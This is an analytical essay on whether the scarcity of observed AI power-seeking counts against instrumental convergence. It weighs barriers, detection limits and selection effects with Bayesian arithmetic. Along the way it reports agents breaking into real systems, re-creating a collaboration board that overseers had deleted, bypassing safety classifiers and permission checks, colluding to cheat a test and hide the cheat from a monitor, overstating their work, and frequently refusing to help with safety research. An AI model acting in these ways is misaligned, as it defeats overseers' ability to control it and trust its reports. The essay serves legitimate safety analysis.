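That is close to what Omohundro and Bostrom described. A model went after money, an identity and access to other people's machines to obtain one secret. This run counts as power-seeking if the term means gaining resources beyond what the task and its overseers allow. But the behavior was hardly spontaneous, because the task was a hacking exercise and the prompt set no limits on which systems the model could attack. The model also wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but that excuse is weaker than it seems. When Anthropic reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the internet was real, Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

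In all four incidents, the models took what they could use for the exercise. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempts to evade oversight. Other agents did coordinate that summer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* describes a company that revoked agents' credentials and deleted the board they were using to collaborate, after which the agents re-created it by another method. That is a form of resistance to overseers, and a defender of instrumental convergence would cite such behaviour in objecting to the word "absence".

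Misbehavior appears to be rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, which describes the company's tests of the model, reports rare cases of the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and very rare cases of it launching other agents with permission checks disabled. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored responses, and they served the user's task. Monitoring found no overtly malicious actions and no long-running strategic deception. Anthropic still raised its estimate of the risk that misalignment would cause catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because of the incidents. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, an independent review of the model that followed in November, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with "low".

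Studies of sabotage have had similar results. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* tested four models as coding assistants inside an AI lab and found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, although two of the models frequently refused to help with the research. In other tests, AISI found that Mythos Preview continued sabotage about twice as often as Opus 4.6.

Models that don't seek power can still misbehave in other ways. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, based mostly on work with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, reports that AI systems oversell their work, play down problems, stop early while claiming to have finished, and often cheat on very hard tasks without making this clear. It attributes this behavior to something like a general drive to appear successful, probably caused by poor grading during training, rather than to coherent misaligned goals or deliberate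 sabotage.

This makes it harder to attribute the absence of power-seeking to training that makes models obedient. If training fails to stop a model from claiming to have finished work that it skipped, then either training is much better at preventing power-seeking than exaggeration, or there is less power-seeking to prevent. The second is plausible because a model can make a half-finished report look complete without acquiring power or resources. But Redwood Research warns that the drive to look successful could grow. A model that wanted to look successful over months instead of minutes might tamper with later checks on its work, and a sufficiently capable one might find that taking control was the surest way to keep looking successful.

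### When something happens and nobody sees it

The evidence so far covers only what people have found. The philosopher Elliott Sober, writing about gaps in the fossil record, distinguishes between something not happening and our not observing it. If two living species share an ancestor, intermediate creatures must once have lived, but we find one only if it fossilised, the fossil survived, and somebody dug in the right place. So a failed search is better evidence that there is no fossil at the dig than that the creature never existed. Similarly, we observe power-seeking in AI only if a model seeks power, the attempt leaves a trace, and somebody looks at the trace and recognises it.

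One of the four incidents clearly illustrates the difference. In January 2026, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into real third-party systems. Anthropic missed the incident when it first searched about 141,000 transcripts, and found it only after discovering in August that other transcripts had also involved internet access. A statement in the spring that no Claude model had attacked a real company would therefore have matched the available evidence but been false. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe either.

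Even an observed incident can be misleading, because one good outcome can hide a tendency that shows up only when the episode is repeated. An internal research model at Anthropic called off its attack as soon as it identified the systems as real, but it kept attacking in most of Anthropic's reruns of the episode.

Models that recognise tests make the problem worse. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the LessWrong writer cheema (2026) examines Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2. An automated judge with access to readings of the model's internal activity concluded that recognition of the test had shaped a real choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. But cheema points out that Anthropic gives little or no indication of how the model's behaviour changed, or by how much. Anthropic faced the same difficulty in follow-up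 work on agentic misalignment. It picked its main cases from transcripts in which the model never mentioned being tested, but admitted that this was far from enough to rule out subtler recognition.

Some models probably behave better when they recognise a test, in which case clean results overstate how well they would behave elsewhere. But a model may also behave worse if it takes the situation for a game. In simulated copies of the PyPI incident, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time, compared with 80% for Mythos 5, and the two newer models did so only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Test recognition therefore makes both good and bad results less informative. Treating good behaviour as a sign of hidden ambition would still repeat Earl Warren's mistake.

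The weakest of the four claims is that models show no sign of reasoning about power, because what a model writes is an incomplete record of how it reaches its answers. In research that Summerfield and colleagues discuss, experimenters gave models a hint to the right answer. The hint often changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning mentioned relying on it only 20–30% of the time. This can undermine monitoring. A monitor that read Mythos 5's reasoning would have missed the PyPI incident, because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. Mythos 5 also admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers. Mythos 5.1 is among the best models Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in their reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

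*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) calls the lack of very significant scheming or collusion perhaps the most important good news in AI safety so far, because it lets people use models to monitor other models. It adds that if models did start scheming, even measuring their alignment would be hard. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment very unlikely, but lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

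One remedy is to test the detectors. Anthropic ran its monitors on the known incidents and found that the new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour, while the classifiers in its coding product would have blocked two of the three main incidents. This fits Brewer's *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, a case study from geology, which argues that scientists are right to appeal to missing evidence even when they hardly expected to find any, because doing so directs them to further assumptions they need to investigate. For AI, one of those assumptions is that somebody would have noticed power-seeking if it had occurred.

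### How much zero cases can rule out

Suppose that researchers check n separate runs and find no power-seeking at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of finding none is (1 − p)^n. The largest rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is the one that satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the rate at about 3/n when n trials produce no cases. A clean record in 300 runs therefore rules out rates above about 1% at that confidence level, but it is consistent with a rate of zero or one in a thousand.

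After the incidents, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts from training, testing and other sources. An automated first pass looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search was not for power-seeking in general, so its result doesn't measure how rare power-seeking is, but its size helps illustrate what a very large search could establish. If a perfect reviewer had read all 481 million transcripts and found no power-seeking, the upper bound on its rate would be about one case in 160 million. At that rate, a service that handled a billion similar sessions a day could still produce about six cases daily.

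Reviewers miss cases, and most transcripts give a model no opportunity to gain power. If a reviewer recognises only one case in ten, the upper bound becomes one in 16 million transcripts. If, in addition, extra power would help the model in only one transcript in 100,000, then the 481 million transcripts contain just 4,810 real opportunities, of which the reviewer can in effect judge 481. Finding no cases would then still allow a rate of up to about one in 160 per opportunity. This bound is more relevant than the per-transcript one to a thesis about what agents do when power would serve their goals.

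The rule also assumes that the trials are independent. This assumption fails if the same circumstance can set off many agents at once, as happened with the 700 or so that attacked Hugging Face. Many cases may then occur close together after a long period with none. Closely related models may also share a fault that none of their tests reveals.

### If a takeover left nobody to record it

A successful AI takeover might kill everyone, leaving no one to report it. Anyone who asks whether such a takeover has happened will therefore find that it hasn't. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. The standard illustration is a prisoner who survives a firing squad of expert marksmen. It seems reasonable for him to conclude that they meant to miss, even though he could never have observed his own death.

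Sober argued that, because of such an effect, the observation that the universe's physical constants permit life is no evidence for a designer. Weisberg (2005), in *Firing squads and fine-tuning*, replied that the same reasoning would force Sober to reject plainly correct inferences in everyday cases, and that Sober was confused about what counts as background knowledge. Our survival is some evidence against a thesis that implied extinction was likely if Weisberg is right, but no evidence against it if Sober's approach applies here.

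How much we correct for the selection effect makes almost no difference today. Suppose that instrumental convergence, if true, gave AI a 1% chance of having killed everyone by now, and that the chance would otherwise be zero. With no selection effect, our survival would have a likelihood ratio of 0.99 and would lower a credence of 50% to about 49.7%. With a complete selection effect, the credence would stay at 50%. Even 1% is a high estimate, because current models are so far from being able to take over. The correction would matter more if systems that could plausibly have taken over had existed for decades.

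It also applies only to takeovers that leave no witnesses. People who had lost control of their institutions could still notice, unless the system hid what it had done, which would be a detection problem. After a failed attempt, many people would be left to report it.

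## How much absence should lower credence when several barriers are in place

In the smoke alarm example, only a flat battery could keep the alarm silent during a fire. At least four barriers could keep current AI models from seeking power even if instrumental convergence is true, and people may also miss power-seeking when it happens. The same arithmetic applies to several barriers and to missed power-seeking.

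Let H be the conditional reading of Goal Pursuit, which concerns only capable agents that plan for lasting outcomes. If H is true, people will see power-seeking in current models only when none of the barriers holds and somebody detects the behaviour. Write c, h, t and g for the probabilities that the capability, horizon, training and goal-structure barriers are missing, and d for the probability that somebody would detect power-seeking if it occurred. If the barriers are independent of one another, then

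P(absence | H) = 1 − d × c × h × t × g

These are degrees of belief about current models as a group. A value of 0.5 for c means that someone thinks it as likely as not that the best models are capable enough for power to be worth seeking, not that half of them are. The training barrier covers only training that suppresses an existing tendency. If training never created the tendency, its absence still counts against H.

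The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. Let c, h and g be 0.5, t be 0.6 and d be 0.8. Let the probability of absence be 0.99 if H is false. The remaining 1% allows for power-seeking with some unrelated cause, such as a model that slips unprompted into the part of a power-hungry machine from a novel. Then

P(absence | H) = 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.94

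The likelihood ratio is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.95, so a credence of 50% in H falls to 48.7%. The fall is small because a model would seek power only if all four barriers were missing, which has a probability of 7.5%. The absence of power-seeking is therefore almost as likely if H is true as if it is false.

A second person thinks that low capability is the only possible barrier and is equally unsure whether it is in place. For her, the probability of absence given H is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6, the ratio is about 0.61, and a credence of 50% falls to 37.7%. A third person thinks that no barrier is stopping current models. He would expect to see power-seeking 80% of the time if H were true, so his ratio is 0.2/0.99, or about 0.2, and his credence falls to 16.8%. All three started from the same credence and saw the same evidence, but their final credences span more than 30 points because they disagree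 about what could be stopping the models.

If someone starts at 50%, their credence in H falls by about a quarter of the difference between the chance of seeing power-seeking if H is true and the chance if H is false, as long as both chances are small. With all four barriers in place, those chances are 6% and 1%, so credence falls by about 1.25 percentage points. The fall is also small from other starting points. Someone who begins at 80% ends at 79.2%, and someone who begins at 20% ends at 19.2%.

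The formula treats power-seeking as certain once every barrier is gone, whereas according to Goal Pursuit it is only likely. If an agent with nothing to stop it would seek power 70% of the time, the first person's credence falls to 49.2% instead of 48.7%, and the third person's to 30.8% instead of 16.8%. The absence of power-seeking counts less against a vaguer thesis because a vaguer thesis predicts less. But 70% is probably too low for the record as a whole, because if most of the unrestrained agents in millions of sessions were inclined to seek power, it would be strange if none did.

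### When barriers stand or fall together

Multiplying the four probabilities is valid only if the barriers are independent, which is doubtful. Reinforcement learning on long tasks might make a model more capable, lengthen its horizon and give it goals that outlast the task, so a developer who does a lot of it could remove three barriers at once.

In the extreme case, the four barriers are either all missing, with probability 0.5, or all present. (This requires lowering the training figure from 0.6 to 0.5.) The chance that nothing stops a model is then 50% instead of 7.5%, and the absence of power-seeking lowers a credence of 50% to 37.7%. This is the same result as with a single barrier, because the four barriers act as one.

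Absence is more telling when the barriers are linked, even though linked barriers may sound more formidable, because a defender of H needs only one barrier to hold to explain the absence. Four independent barriers will rarely all be missing, while four linked ones will be missing together as often as any one of them is. Similarly, a hospital with four backup generators is much better protected if each has its own fuel than if all four draw on the same tank.

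However the barriers are linked, the probability that all four are missing can't exceed the smallest of the separate probabilities, which is 0.5 here. With a 0.8 probability of detection, credence therefore can't fall below 37.7%. Someone who gives equal weight to the barriers being fully linked and fully independent ends up with a credence of 43.8%.

Barriers can also be linked in a person's beliefs without having a common cause. A forecaster might give each of four barriers a 50% chance of being missing because she can't decide between two views of current models. On the first, models are tightly restrained and each barrier has a 10% chance of being missing. On the second, they are barely restrained and the chance is 90%. If she multiplies her four averages, she gets a 6% chance that all the barriers are missing and a final credence of 49.0%. If she instead calculates the chance that all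 four are missing under each view and then averages the results, she gets 33%, nearly all of it from the second view, and her final credence is 42.7%. Anyone whose doubts about the four barriers come from one general doubt about how restrained current models are should use the second method.

Links can also make the barriers less likely to be missing together. Developers who see a model becoming more capable and more independent may train it harder to respect limits. If the training barrier is missing 60% of the time overall, but only 30% of the time when the other three are missing, the chance of visible power-seeking under H halves to 3%, and credence falls only to 49.5%. Which kind of link is stronger depends on whether developers' efforts to restrain models keep pace with their efforts to make them useful.

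### What longer tasks reveal about capability and horizon

By late 2026, a value of 0.5 looked low for both capability and horizon. Much of the evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. The name is easy to misread because the 50% is an average across tasks, and the success rate on a single task can be very different. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

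Time horizons grew quickly during the year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports time horizons of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. The Opus 4.6 estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to test such a model. In January, Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 24 hours, and her 80th percentile was about 40 hours.

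*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newer evaluations in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this task length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. METR had added much longer tasks by then, so the new figure isn't strictly comparable with Cotra's forecast, but it is close to the top of her range. OpenAI had announced in September that it had an automated "research intern", which its *Research acceleration* (2026) defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

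The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis that allows for uncertainty about how long people take, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, turning a 40-hour horizon into 17 hours or 92. Multiplying task length by the same factor also doesn't always add the same difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of two and 30 minutes. A tenfold increase from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

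Models appear less capable in real work than METR-based estimates suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares these estimates with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. He estimates that models can complete real tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% reliability. The METR-based estimates are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. OpenAI's own figures for November vary widely by type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, its agents finished without help 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours, but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of trained models.

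One reason for the gap is that reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, which takes judgement, and its staff found none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

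A bid for power requires both kinds of ability. Breaking into a server is more like a METR task, because a stolen password either works or doesn't. Keeping control of that server for a year is more like messy real work, because the system would have to pay for computing, avoid suspicion, and adapt to people trying to remove it, with no program to score its progress. A model can therefore be good at the first stage of gaining power long before it is good at the later ones.

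METR's assessment of agents inside AI companies, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, fits this description. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR defined a "rogue deployment" as a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of early 2026 plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but not the means to make them highly robust. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

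METR's later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

The horizon barrier needs separate evidence, because a time horizon measures task difficulty rather than how long an agent works. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent that is five times as fast would finish a task that takes a person 40 hours in eight hours. If a 20-minute break-in doubled the agent's speed, it would save time on any task that would otherwise take the agent more than 40 minutes, and it would cut the eight-hour task to four hours and 20 minutes. A long task can therefore give an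 agent reason to acquire resources even if the agent cares about nothing after the task ends.

Suppose c rises to 0.9 and h to 0.8, while the other figures stay the same. The chance of seeing power-seeking if H is true becomes 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5, or about 17%, and absence lowers a credence of 50% to 45.5%. Absence now counts against H more than three times as strongly as it did at the start, though the effect is still modest.

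A c of 0.9 is defensible for small bids for power, such as taking over a few servers, but much too high for seizing lasting control of a country or the world. If c is 0.1 for a takeover, and a takeover would be impossible if H were false, then the absence of one lowers a 50% credence in H only to 49.5%. The scarcity of small bids is therefore better evidence against H than the lack of large ones, which is well explained by the weakness of current models.

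### Should weak models have made botched attempts?

Critics of the thesis reply that weakness is a poor explanation even for the absence of large bids for power, because weak agents can still try. Current models misread instructions, overrate their own work and invent quotations. If they wanted power and held back only because they expected to fail, they should sometimes misjudge their chances and make a hopeless attempt. They could easily think of trying, since their training data includes many stories about machines taking over the world. Researchers should also often catch models considering a takeover and rejecting it as unrealistic.

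How much the absence of power-seeking should lower credence depends on how often models consider seeking power. Suppose a model considers it n times and wrongly decides to go ahead with probability m each time. The probability that it never tries is (1 − m)^n. If one in every 100,000 of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched contained a decision about whether to seek power, n would be 4,810. With an error rate of one in 1,000, the probability of no attempts would be about 0.8%. If there were only 100 such decisions, it would be about 90%.

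If models often considered seizing power and rejected it only because it was too risky, the lack of botched attempts would be very surprising. This suggests that they seldom consider it. H could still be true if they have short horizons or don't plan for lasting outcomes, but then those traits, rather than weakness, would explain why they don't try.

A defender of the capability explanation could reply that the calculation wrongly assumes independent errors. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so if one copy correctly judges that a bid would fail, nearly all the others probably will too. The defender could add that some judgements are hard to get wrong. A poor chess player misjudges most positions but still knows that he would lose to the world champion. Similarly, models could make thousands of mistakes about spreadsheets without ever concluding that they could overthrow a government.

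On this view, failed attempts should be common only where success is uncertain, as it might be with keeping a password or copying files to another machine. But if Tarsney is right, instrumental convergence predicts little about such modest bids for power. The critic's argument is then strongest for intermediate bids, which are large enough that many different goals would favour them but small enough that a model could mistakenly expect to succeed.

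Low capability may also stop a model from considering a bid for power. A model that can summarise a film about a robot uprising won't necessarily think of seizing power as a way to complete a task of its own, such as fixing a spreadsheet. The idea is common in training data, but that shows only that the model could produce it when asked.

AI models can be compared to office workers. Some office workers make mistakes every day, yet hardly any try to take over the country. A defender of H can say that they have no path to power, and that one who became president would think about seizing it much more. The critic can say that seizing power isn't part of the job, and that a model trained to play a helpful office worker would do the same work better and faster as it improved. The two accounts predict the same behavior from today's models but different behavior from much more capable ones. If the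 critic is right, greater capability alone won't produce power-seeking, because the model would still lack a goal that power would serve.

Events in July 2026 support the critic on one point. In *Ajeya Cotra* (Patel, 2026), Cotra explained that the OpenAI agents were taking a hacking test in which roughly 30–40% of the problems were accidentally impossible, and that their training had made them very persistent. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had set up, and they exchanged 70,000 messages to help one another cheat. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on any problem in the test. They then spent five days looking for ways to hide it from an AI they expected to check their transcripts.

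Those agents took large risks for a test score, so it's hard to believe that caution alone keeps such agents from trying to gain lasting power. More likely, they had no goal for which lasting power seemed worth seeking, or training had taught them to avoid seeking it in particular.

Fully accepting the critic's argument means setting c to 1 in the formula, because weakness no longer counts as a barrier to an attempt. Credence then falls to 47.1% instead of 48.7% for the person who believed in four possible barriers, and to 16.8% instead of 37.7% for the person who thought weakness was the only one. The argument should therefore greatly lower the credence of anyone who defends H by saying only that current models are too weak, but have little effect on anyone with independent reasons to think that horizons, training or goals would prevent an attempt.

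### Which inputs the answer depends on

The table shows how the result changes with the inputs. Every row starts from a credence of 50% and assumes a 99% chance of absence if H is false. The "late-2026 figures" are the illustrative values of 0.9 for capability and 0.8 for horizon.

| Inputs | Chance of seeing power-seeking if H is true | Credence in H after seeing none |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 6.0% | 48.7% |
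| Starting figures, detection at 0.4 | 3.0% | 49.5% |
| Starting figures, certain detection | 7.5% | 48.3% |
| Starting figures, no training barrier | 10.0% | 47.6% |
| Starting figures, no capability or horizon barrier | 24.0% | 43.4% |
| Late-2026 figures | 17.3% | 45.5% |
| Late-2026 figures, no training barrier | 28.8% | 41.8% |
| Late-2026 figures, no goal-structure barrier | 34.6% | 39.8% |
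| Late-2026 figures, neither of those barriers | 57.6% | 30.0% |
| No barriers | 80.0% | 16.8% |

Better detection makes little difference while the barriers are strong, because there is probably no power-seeking to detect. With the starting figures, raising d from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the final credence by only 0.3 percentage points. With no barriers, the same improvement lowers it from 16.8% to 4.8%. Monitoring therefore provides stronger evidence about H as the barriers disappear.

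Even if models became so capable, and their tasks so long, that ability and task length were no longer barriers, the absence of power-seeking would still leave credence in H at 43.4%, provided the figures for training and goal structure didn't change. To learn much more from good behaviour, researchers would have to find out what goals current models have and what training has suppressed. If training and goal structure also turned out not to be barriers, and models still didn't seek power, that would be strong evidence against H.

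A single barrier that almost certainly holds can make the others nearly irrelevant. Suppose someone is 90% sure that current models don't plan towards lasting outcomes, so that g is 0.1. With the late-2026 figures, absence then leaves their credence at 49.4%, and no amount of evidence about capability, horizons or training could lower it much further. Someone who agrees with Byrnes that language models are the wrong kind of system to test the thesis on is roughly in this position. Someone who thinks the spread of reinforcement learning has already made models plan for lasting outcomes should put g near 1 and treat the same absence as stronger evidence against the thesis.

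The formula fixes the chance of power-seeking if H is false at 1%, which causes an error when the barriers are very strong. If they reduce the chance of seeing power-seeking under H to less than 1%, the likelihood ratio rises above 1, and good behaviour wrongly counts as evidence for instrumental convergence. This would repeat Earl Warren's mistake. Barriers that stopped nearly all power-seeking under H would also stop much of the power-seeking that would occur if H were false, so the 1% should fall too. When barriers are that strong, absence should barely change our credence in H.

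That 1% matters far more if power-seeking has appeared. With the starting figures, the probability of seeing spontaneous power-seeking would be 6% if H is true and 1% if it is false. The likelihood ratio would be 6, and a credence of 50% would rise to 85.7%. One clear case would therefore raise credence in the thesis much more than a clean record would lower it.

People disagree about whether July's attack was such a case. Mowshowitz read METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), and wrote in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (thezvi, 2026) that the findings were even closer to "exactly what has been predicted" than he had thought possible. The technology writer Glyn Moody (2026) counts three major incidents in which agents escaped containment and took unauthorised actions, but he objects that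 calling the agents "rogue" unhelpfully anthropomorphises them and obscures important issues.

The ratio of 6 is too high for this incident, because the 1% was meant for power-seeking that nothing in the situation encourages. These agents were taking a hacking test full of impossible problems, after training that rewarded persistence, so they might well have broken into other systems even if H were false. If the attack had a probability of 50% given H and 40% otherwise, the ratio would be 1.25 and a credence of 50% would rise to 55.6%. That rise would still be larger than the fall from 50% to 45.5% that the late-2026 figures give for a clean record.

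## How explanations that can all be true compete for support

The absence of power-seeking affects credence in each barrier as well as in the thesis. People often attribute the absence entirely to one barrier. For example, *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, cites a systematic review that found no clear example of fully intentional power-seeking in current systems. The reviewers thought this was probably because the systems were not yet sophisticated enough, rather than because the theory was wrong. But any of the other three barriers could also be present.

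### Direct and indirect competition

Schupbach and Glass (2017) argue in *Hypothesis Competition beyond Mutual Exclusivity* that two hypotheses can compete, directly or indirectly, even when both may be true. Philosophers of science often assume instead that competing hypotheses exclude one another.

Hypotheses compete directly when each makes the other less likely, whatever the evidence. If a detective knows that Smith and Jones are sworn enemies, then any evidence that Smith was the robber also counts against Jones, because the two are unlikely to have worked together.

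Hypotheses compete indirectly when they explain the same evidence, so that accepting one leaves less need for the other. Glass and Schupbach, in *Conjunctive Explanations*, give the standard example of wet grass, which either overnight rain or a sprinkler would explain. Both could have happened, but someone who sees wet grass and then learns that the sprinkler was on should think rain less likely than before. This loss of support is called explaining away.

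The extinction of the dinosaurs, about 66 million years ago, shows how hard it can be to tell whether explanations compete. One hypothesis is that an asteroid or comet struck what is now Mexico, and another is that huge volcanic eruptions in India changed the climate. The impact does not make the eruptions less likely, so the two don't compete directly. In 2010, however, one group of scientists argued against the volcanic hypothesis mainly on the grounds that the impact could explain the evidence by itself. Their critics replied that the evidence was much more probable if both had happened. Other researchers later suggested that the impact had sped up the eruptions. If so, proof of the impact might support the volcanic hypothesis.

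Write A and B for two explanations and E for the evidence. Schupbach and Glass's condition for competition is

P(A | B and E) < P(A | E)

so A and B compete if learning that B is true would make A less probable, once we already have the evidence. If A and B are independent before the evidence comes in, this is equivalent to

P(E | only A) × P(E | only B) > P(E | both) × P(E | neither)

In an example from Schupbach and Glass, two explanations, A and B, each start with a probability of 10%. The evidence has a probability of 0.8 if both are true and 0.08 if neither is. The product of those two numbers is 0.064, whose square root is about 0.25, so A and B compete if the evidence has a probability above about 0.25 when only one of them is true. If that probability is 0.5, learning that B is true lowers the probability of A, given the evidence, from 33% to 15%. If it is only 0.1, learning that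 B is true raises the probability of A from 19% to 47%, because neither explanation makes the evidence likely without the other. Similarly, if a cheque needs two signatures and the bank has paid it, finding one director's signature makes it more likely that the other director signed too.

Barriers to power-seeking are far above that threshold, because each one is enough to prevent the behaviour. Each alone therefore gives the absence a probability of 1, and a second barrier cannot raise it.

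### What the absence does for each barrier

Suppose the conditional reading of Goal Pursuit is true, and use the barrier model's starting figures. The capability, horizon and goal-structure barriers each have a 50% chance of being in place, the training barrier has a 40% chance, and people would detect power-seeking 80% of the time.

If low capability is the only possible barrier that could keep models from seeking power, then seeing no power-seeking is strong evidence that the barrier is in place. With the barrier, we would certainly see none. Without it, models would seek power, and we would see none only if nobody noticed, which has a probability of 0.2. The likelihood ratio is therefore 5, which raises credence in the capability barrier from 50% to 83%.

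When all four barriers are possible, an absence of power-seeking is likely even if models are capable enough, because at least one of the other three barriers is probably in place. Without the capability barrier, the probability of this absence is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.88. The likelihood ratio therefore falls to 1/0.88, or about 1.14, and credence in the capability barrier rises only to 53%.

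What people then learn about the other barriers can matter more than the absence did.

| What someone learns, besides the absence | Credence in the capability barrier |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 53% |
| The horizon barrier is in place | 50% |
| The horizon barrier is missing | 57% |
| The horizon and goal-structure barriers are missing | 66% |
| All three other barriers are missing | 83% |

If we are certain that short horizons are preventing power-seeking, its absence gives no information about whether models are capable, and credence that they are incapable returns to its starting point of 50%. Explaining away removes only the support that the absence had provided. It does not push credence below 50%, because short horizons are not evidence that models are capable.

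The later rows may be harder to reason about without doing the sums, because they involve learning that nothing is preventing a behaviour that has not occurred. In the experiments reported in *Explaining away, augmentation, and the assumption of independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) found that people struggled with evidence against negative evidence, much as they do with double negatives.

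An observation is overdetermined when several explanations are each enough to account for it. Such an observation therefore gives little support to any single explanation, but it can still strongly support the claim that at least one of them is true. With the starting figures, the probability that some barrier is in place rises from 92.5% to 98.4%, which multiplies the odds by five. The odds of the capability barrier increase by the same factor when it has no competing explanations.

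The claim that models are too weak to seek power is also easily confused with the claim that weakness is the only thing stopping them. After updating on the absence of power-seeking, the first has a probability of 53% and the second 8%. Someone who expects models to seek power once they are capable enough is relying on the second claim. The reviewers cited in *Institutional AI* may well be right that current systems lack sophistication, but that would not imply that more sophisticated systems will seek power.

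### Henderson's case for exclusive rivals

In *On the mutual exclusivity of competing hypotheses*, Henderson (2022) defends the traditional assumption that competing theories exclude one another. She argues that scientists compare theories at more than one level. At the higher level, they ask which causes can produce an effect at all, and at the lower level they fill in details such as how strong each cause was.

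One of her examples is the old belief that some animals, such as eels, could arise from mud as well as from parents. The rival theory is that living things come only from other living things. Both theories allow for a pond in which every eel had parents, so both can fit all the animals anyone has seen. But they conflict over whether mud can produce an eel, and only one of them can be right about that.

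Henderson represents such theories as causal graphs, diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect. One graph of the dinosaurs' extinction has an arrow from the impact alone, and a rival graph has arrows from both the impact and the volcanoes. The two graphs make the same predictions if the volcanic arrow has zero strength. Henderson argues that they are still different theories about how the world works, so we can legitimately treat them as mutually exclusive.

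Two views of current AI models are exclusive in this sense. On the one-barrier view, only low capability could prevent power-seeking, while on the four-barrier view, any of four barriers could. If Goal Pursuit is true, the absence of power-seeking has a probability of 0.6 on the one-barrier view and 0.94 on the four-barrier view. Someone who began with equal credence in each should now give the four-barrier view a credence of 61%. Henderson notes that such comparisons often favour the theory with fewer causes, provided that it accounts for the data, but here the one-barrier view accounts for the data less well.

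Given both views, this person should have about 65% credence in the capability barrier, between the 83% implied by the one-barrier view and the 53% implied by the other. Doubting that the other barriers are possible therefore increases the support for low capability.

Glass and Schupbach accept that scientists can compare whole models in this way, but point out that choosing a model leaves another question open. A doctor may know that colds, flu and malaria can all cause a patient's symptoms and still have to work out which of them the patient has. Similarly, people who agree that four barriers are possible can disagree about which are in place, and more than one could be.

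### Why the explanations need not add up to 100%

Someone asked why models don't seek power might answer "40% weakness, 30% training, 20% short tasks and 10% the wrong kind of goals". If these figures are credences in the four barriers, they don't have to add up to 100%, because more than one barrier can be in place at once. With the starting figures, the credences after taking the absence of power-seeking into account are 53%, 53%, 53% and 43%. They add up to about 202%, which means the expected number of barriers in place is about two.

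Forcing the figures to add up to 100% leads to bad inferences later. Suppose researchers prove that training has suppressed a tendency to seek power. Training's share would then rise to 100% and the other three shares would fall to zero, as if the researchers had also proved that models are capable and far-sighted and have lasting goals. The probability of each of the other three explanations should fall only from 53% to 50%.

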